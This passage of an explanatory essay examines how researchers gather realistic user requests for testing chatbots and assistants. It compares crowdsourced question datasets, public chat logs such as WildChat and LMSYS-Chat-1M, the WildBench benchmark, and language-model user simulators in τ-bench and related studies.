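*QuAC* (Choi, He and colleagues, 2018) collected questions through conversations in which the person asking could not see the answer. One crowd worker, the "student", asked questions after seeing the opening paragraph of a Wikipedia article and the title of one of its sections. Another, the "teacher", could read the section and replied with an extract from it or with "no answer". Of the 98,407 questions, 20.2% had no answer in the section. The questions averaged 6.5 tokens, compared with 11 in SQuAD, partly because students could refer back to earlier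 questions and had no text to paraphrase. About half asked for more than a single fact, such as what someone's childhood was like.

Hiding the text from the student did less to correct the choice of questions. The researchers chose the articles, almost all of them about people, and their filters favoured entertainers. After each answer, the teacher, who had read the text, also indicated whether the student should pursue the subject, which steered the student toward what the text covered.

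The students also didn't need the answers. Choi and colleagues paid workers for each completed turn and raised the rate as conversations grew longer. In a sample of 100 questions, 11 only asked for more, such as what other acting somebody had done. In a conversation about the Norman invasion of Ireland, a student asked whether invasions were common. The teacher had no answer, so the student asked, "Are there any other interesting aspects about this article?" This student only needed the conversation to continue, whereas someone who wanted to know about invasions would have rephrased the question or looked elsewhere.

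Dasigi and colleagues paid QASPER's question writers by the hour, which removes that incentive but doesn't make them need the answers. They did not have to use the answers, so they had no chance to find out that one didn't help and come back with a better question. QuAC's questions cost an average of $0.33 each, or about $32,000 for all the conversations. A research project can afford that, but QuAC's question writers didn't need the answers either.

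### Logs of real conversations

People who already use a chatbot bring their own needs. For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to anyone who agreed to let them publish the conversations. They collected just over a million conversations between April 2023 and May 2024. One person wrote "buying a car from a junkyard that hasnt ran since 1975", without saying whether they wanted a price, a checklist or a warning. Another asked why it is important to preserve "africa's national rainforest", although Africa has no single national rainforest.

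*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) released a million conversations that users had with 25 models on the website that hosts Chatbot Arena. Nobody assigned topics or gave users the answers in either collection, so logs like these can correct all four distortions, though they have their own biases.

The users in collected chat logs may be unusual. Zhao and colleagues suspect that many of theirs worked in IT or came from Reddit communities where people had shared the link. Zheng and colleagues describe most of theirs as hobbyists and researchers trying out the latest models. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) calls the LMSYS conversations "evaluation sessions" in which users probe and compare models. Some of these users presumably knew the answers to their questions. Zheng and colleagues also found groups of near-identical requests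 that scripts had probably submitted. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) excludes data from September 2024 onward in a later version of WildChat because of large spikes in activity.

The WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M conversation logs would give a developer different ideas of what users want. In a sample of WildChat conversations, 61.9% of opening requests were for creative writing or help with writing, 6.7% were for code and 6.3% were for facts. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, coding and software were the most common subjects. *WildVis* (2024) found a cluster of requests for Midjourney image prompts in WildChat and a cluster about chemistry in LMSYS-Chat-1M.

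People adapt their requests to what they think a chatbot can do, much as Taylor's library users adapted theirs. About three-quarters of WildChat's conversations used GPT-3.5, and users who found that it did a task badly had reason to stop requesting it. A log from 2023 is probably weak evidence of what people would ask a more capable system to do.

For WildChat, Zhao and colleagues used software to remove names, phone numbers and other personal details, but acknowledged that people could still link conversations from the same user. Users had to consent twice before they could chat, which may have discouraged them from discussing a worrying symptom or a legal problem. Anonymity may also have attracted people with requests they would not make under their own names, and at least one of two automatic filters flagged 10.46% of user messages as toxic. Companies hold larger logs, from users who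 are more typical, but rarely release them. *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, for example, analyzes conversations from Microsoft's Bing Copilot that its researchers could not publish, and repeats the analysis on WildChat.

**No known right answer.** Lin, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *WildBench*, had to find a way to score responses when they turned WildChat conversations into a benchmark of 1,024 tasks:

1. They removed requests of fewer than 10 or more than 3,000 tokens, along with toxic, non-English and near-duplicate ones.
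2. Three language models rated the difficulty of the rest, and the researchers discarded tasks that all three found easy.
3. Human reviewers removed nonsensical requests, with the help of a model's summary of what each user wanted.
4. Two language models wrote a checklist of 5 to 10 questions for each task, which people then reviewed. A language model uses the checklist to judge responses.

WildBench's checklist for one user's request, an essay about a G20 summit, covers whether the essay exceeds 1,200 words and includes ancient Indian historical references, both of which the user had requested. Checklists work well for requests this explicit, but when a request leaves out something important, the models that write the checklist have to guess what the user wanted. WildBench scores correlate closely with Chatbot Arena ratings (0.95 or higher for the top models), but many Arena voters don't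 know the right answer.

The filtering also brings back some of the distortion that logs can correct. A query such as "headache stiff neck causes" would be too short for WildBench. Zheng and colleagues built a benchmark from their own log by having a language model score each prompt, which they reported filtered out "trivial or ambiguous" ones. They had a good reason to filter, because prompts that don't separate good models from bad ones are of little use for ranking them, even if they are typical of what people type. GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 on 52% of the 50 highest-scoring prompts and only 22% of the 50 lowest-scoring.

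### Simulated users

A log can't respond to a clarifying question, so researchers often have a language model play the user. *τ-bench* (2024) is a widely used example, with 115 tasks for an online shop's customer service agent and 50 for an airline's. It works as follows:

1. The simulated customer receives written instructions that describe its goal and any conditions.
2. The agent receives the company's policies and access to its database, but not the customer's instructions.
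3. The two exchange messages while the agent looks up records and changes them.
4. A program checks whether the final database matches the one correct outcome and whether the agent supplied the required information.

*MUA-RL* (2025) notes that each instruction is "crafted to ensure a single correct outcome". The instruction writer therefore has to decide on the outcome and include every preference that affects it. The simulated customer may reveal these preferences gradually, which makes the details more realistic, but it has them from the start. A real customer may not have decided between a refund and an exchange.

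Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people take the simulator's place on all 165 tasks, and compared them with 31 simulators. The agent was always GPT-5.2. To measure how closely a simulator resembled people on a given behaviour, they used

similarity = 100 × 2 × (smaller value) / (sum of both values)

GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people in 15.3% of theirs, so its similarity on politeness is 100 × 2 × 15.3 / 64.3, or about 48. The researchers combined such figures into four scores, for style of communication, sharing of information, clarification and reactions to errors. They added a score for whether the agent succeeded as often as it did with people and another for whether the simulator rated the agent as people did. The overall index is the average of the six. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the best simulator,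 it is

(45.1 + 86.6 + 74.5 + 87.6 + 88.1 + 74.3) / 6 ≈ 76.0

When the researchers compared groups of people with one another, the index was 92.7.

The simulators were generally too cooperative and gave too much information at once. In one task, when the agent asked for a name and postcode, the human participant typed just "Daiki Johnson 80273" and needed eight turns to return an air purifier. GPT-4o replied in full sentences, volunteered that it didn't remember the order number, and finished in three turns. Only 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29.0% of people's. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators.

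Better instructions did not easily fix this. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty and show frustration after errors. It became less polite, as intended, but expressed uncertainty about twice as often as people did. Its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on 50 tasks.

Allowing only one correct outcome also affected the scoring. People judged that the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that the program scored as failures. Some of these people may have missed a mistake in the database, but the program can also reject a solution that would satisfy a customer.

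### When simulators make agents look worse

Simulated users can make agents look either worse or better than they do with real people. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) chose 18 of τ-bench's retail tasks, three at each of six difficulty levels based on how often GPT-4o had succeeded in five attempts with a simulated customer. They then gave the tasks to people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. On the hardest tasks, where the agent had never succeeded with the simulator, it succeeded with 30.8% of the American participants. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time with the simulator, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with people.

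These errors partly cancel out in the average. The average success rate with the simulator was (0 + 20 + 40 + 60 + 80 + 100) / 6 = 50%, close to the 45.2% with American participants. But at a given level of difficulty, the two rates differed by 15.1 percentage points on average. A developer who uses a simulator can therefore get a roughly correct overall score and still misjudge which tasks need work.

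Some of the underestimate on the hardest tasks may be chance, because the researchers sorted the tasks using the same five simulated attempts that they compared with people. An agent that succeeds on a task 30% of the time will fail five times in a row with probability 0.7⁵, or about 17%.

An agent's measured success also depends on which model simulates the customer. Across all 115 retail tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. The simulator also matched some groups of people less closely than others, with an average gap at a given difficulty of 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English.

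The people in both studies worked from written instructions, like the participants in the headache trial. Zhou and colleagues also used a language model to screen out participants who had not played their part well enough, for instance by inventing facts. The 92.7 therefore measures how closely groups of people playing a role resemble one another. A customer whose own parcel has gone missing might misremember the order or change their mind. Both studies are good evidence that models and people behave differently when following the same script, but neither study can show how the models or the role-players differ from someone with a real problem.

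A simulator may also score high on likeness despite having important faults. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) applied four existing evaluation methods to a simulated user that gave one agent more favourable feedback. None detected the favouritism, although it changed the agents' scores and rankings. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) found that 24 simulators failed to reproduce the range of real users' behaviour on coding and writing tasks. As a first step toward a solution, the researchers combined pairs of simulators that behaved differently.

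### Simulators trained on real users' messages

Language models are unusually helpful when they play the user, perhaps because developers train most of them to be helpful assistants. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) instead trained models on the user's side of 343,951 WildChat conversations. GPT-4o first summarised in general terms what each user wanted. These "user language models" then learned to predict each of the user's messages from the summary and the conversation so far, and to recognise when the user would leave. The researchers provided a summary because the simulator would be impossible to direct without one, but kept it vague so that the simulator wouldn't just repeat the details.

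Naous and colleagues tested their larger model, UserLM-8b, on 65 maths and programming tasks, with GPT-4o as the assistant. The assistant scored 74.6% when another copy of GPT-4o played the user and 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. They conclude that more realistic users expose weaknesses in assistants. However, UserLM-8b scored only 62.0 on Zhou and colleagues' index, well below the best general-purpose models.

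The two studies used UserLM-8b for different tasks. Naous and colleagues gave it only a general aim and mainly measured whether it behaved like someone chatting with an assistant. It did well, scoring 63.5 out of 100 at predicting when real users would end a conversation, compared with 1.4 for GPT-4o. In τ-bench, it had to play a customer and keep track of specific facts and conditions. It sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent, and it sounded certain in 10.6% of its messages, compared with 1.0% of people's. The agent being tested succeeded less often with UserLM-8b than with people, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to UserLM-8b's limited ability to follow complex instructions. A small model trained on ordinary chats can plausibly write like a user but still follow a script poorly.

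The same weakness may account for some of the drop to 57.4%. UserLM-8b conveyed only about 76% of the information in each task, compared with about 85% for GPT-4o. It also added demands that were not in the task more often (43.8% versus 1.1%), such as forbidding Python's built-in "min" and "max" functions. Real users do such things too, but an assistant can fail because the user phrases a request awkwardly, never supplies a necessary fact, or changes the task. The 17-point drop combines all of these, so it doesn't prove that the simulation is realistic.

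A more direct test is whether training an assistant with a simulator makes it better for people. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained copies of one small assistant with different simulators and kept everything else the same. They compared each copy with the original assistant on WildBench, and two of the copies in a study with 283 people.

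| Simulator used in training | Win rate on WildBench | Win rate with people |
|---|---|---|
| Model told to play a user | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| The same, with real opening messages | 59.9% | Not tested |
| Model told to play users with different personalities | 61.3% | Not tested |
| Model trained on WildChat users' messages | 68.4% | 58.1% |

A win rate of 50% means no improvement, so people saw no benefit from training with the ordinary simulator. The WildBench results may favour the simulator trained on WildChat, because WildBench's tasks come from the same source, but this can't explain why people also preferred the assistant trained with that simulator. Compared with the ordinary simulator, the trained one helped most with creative writing and made no significant difference to maths or coding. This fits the explanation for UserLM-8b's mixed results, since creative writing depends more on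 the user's changing wishes and less on fixed facts.

Simulated users trained on real messages can still have some information about how the conversation ends. In both projects, a model summarised each user's aim after reading the whole conversation. If a real user worked out what they wanted only halfway through, the simulated user could have that aim from the start.

### Realistic tests and cheaper training data

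Researchers who can afford only a few realistic requests have to decide where to use them. The arithmetic supports the advice of de Vries and colleagues to save them for testing and train on cheaper data. If an assistant succeeds on about half of n requests, the 95% margin of error on its score is roughly

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / n)

This is about 10 percentage points for 100 requests and 5 points for 400. A few hundred requests would therefore be enough to reveal a gap as large as the 14 points between people and the most generous simulator in Zhou and colleagues' study.

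Seshadri and colleagues expected each task to take participants about 10 minutes. At QASPER's average rate of $25 an hour, 400 such conversations would cost about $1,700. Collecting 30,000, roughly the number of requests in InstructGPT's final training stage, would cost $125,000. These figures exclude the cost of judging the responses, which could be much higher for medical or legal questions.

The test should involve live users where possible. De Vries and colleagues point out that replaying a recorded conversation assumes that the system has responded correctly up to that point, so it can't show whether the system would recover from its own mistakes. As a compromise for comparing agents, Zhou and colleagues suggest running the full set of tasks with simulators, having people complete a smaller set that includes easy and hard tasks from each domain, and reporting whether the ranking changes.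 Researchers should also use separate groups of people to improve a simulator and to test it.

A realistic test can show that an assistant guesses too often, but training on complete requests gives it no practice in asking for missing details. Suh and colleagues' results suggest that a simulator trained on real messages can provide some of that practice, though building one requires a large log of such messages.

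A small sample of real requests will also contain very few emergencies. If one headache message in 200 came from someone with a brain haemorrhage, a test with 400 headache messages would include about two of these cases. An assistant could miss both and still score 99.5%. Developers would need to add cases written by doctors who know the diagnosis and report the results on those cases separately.
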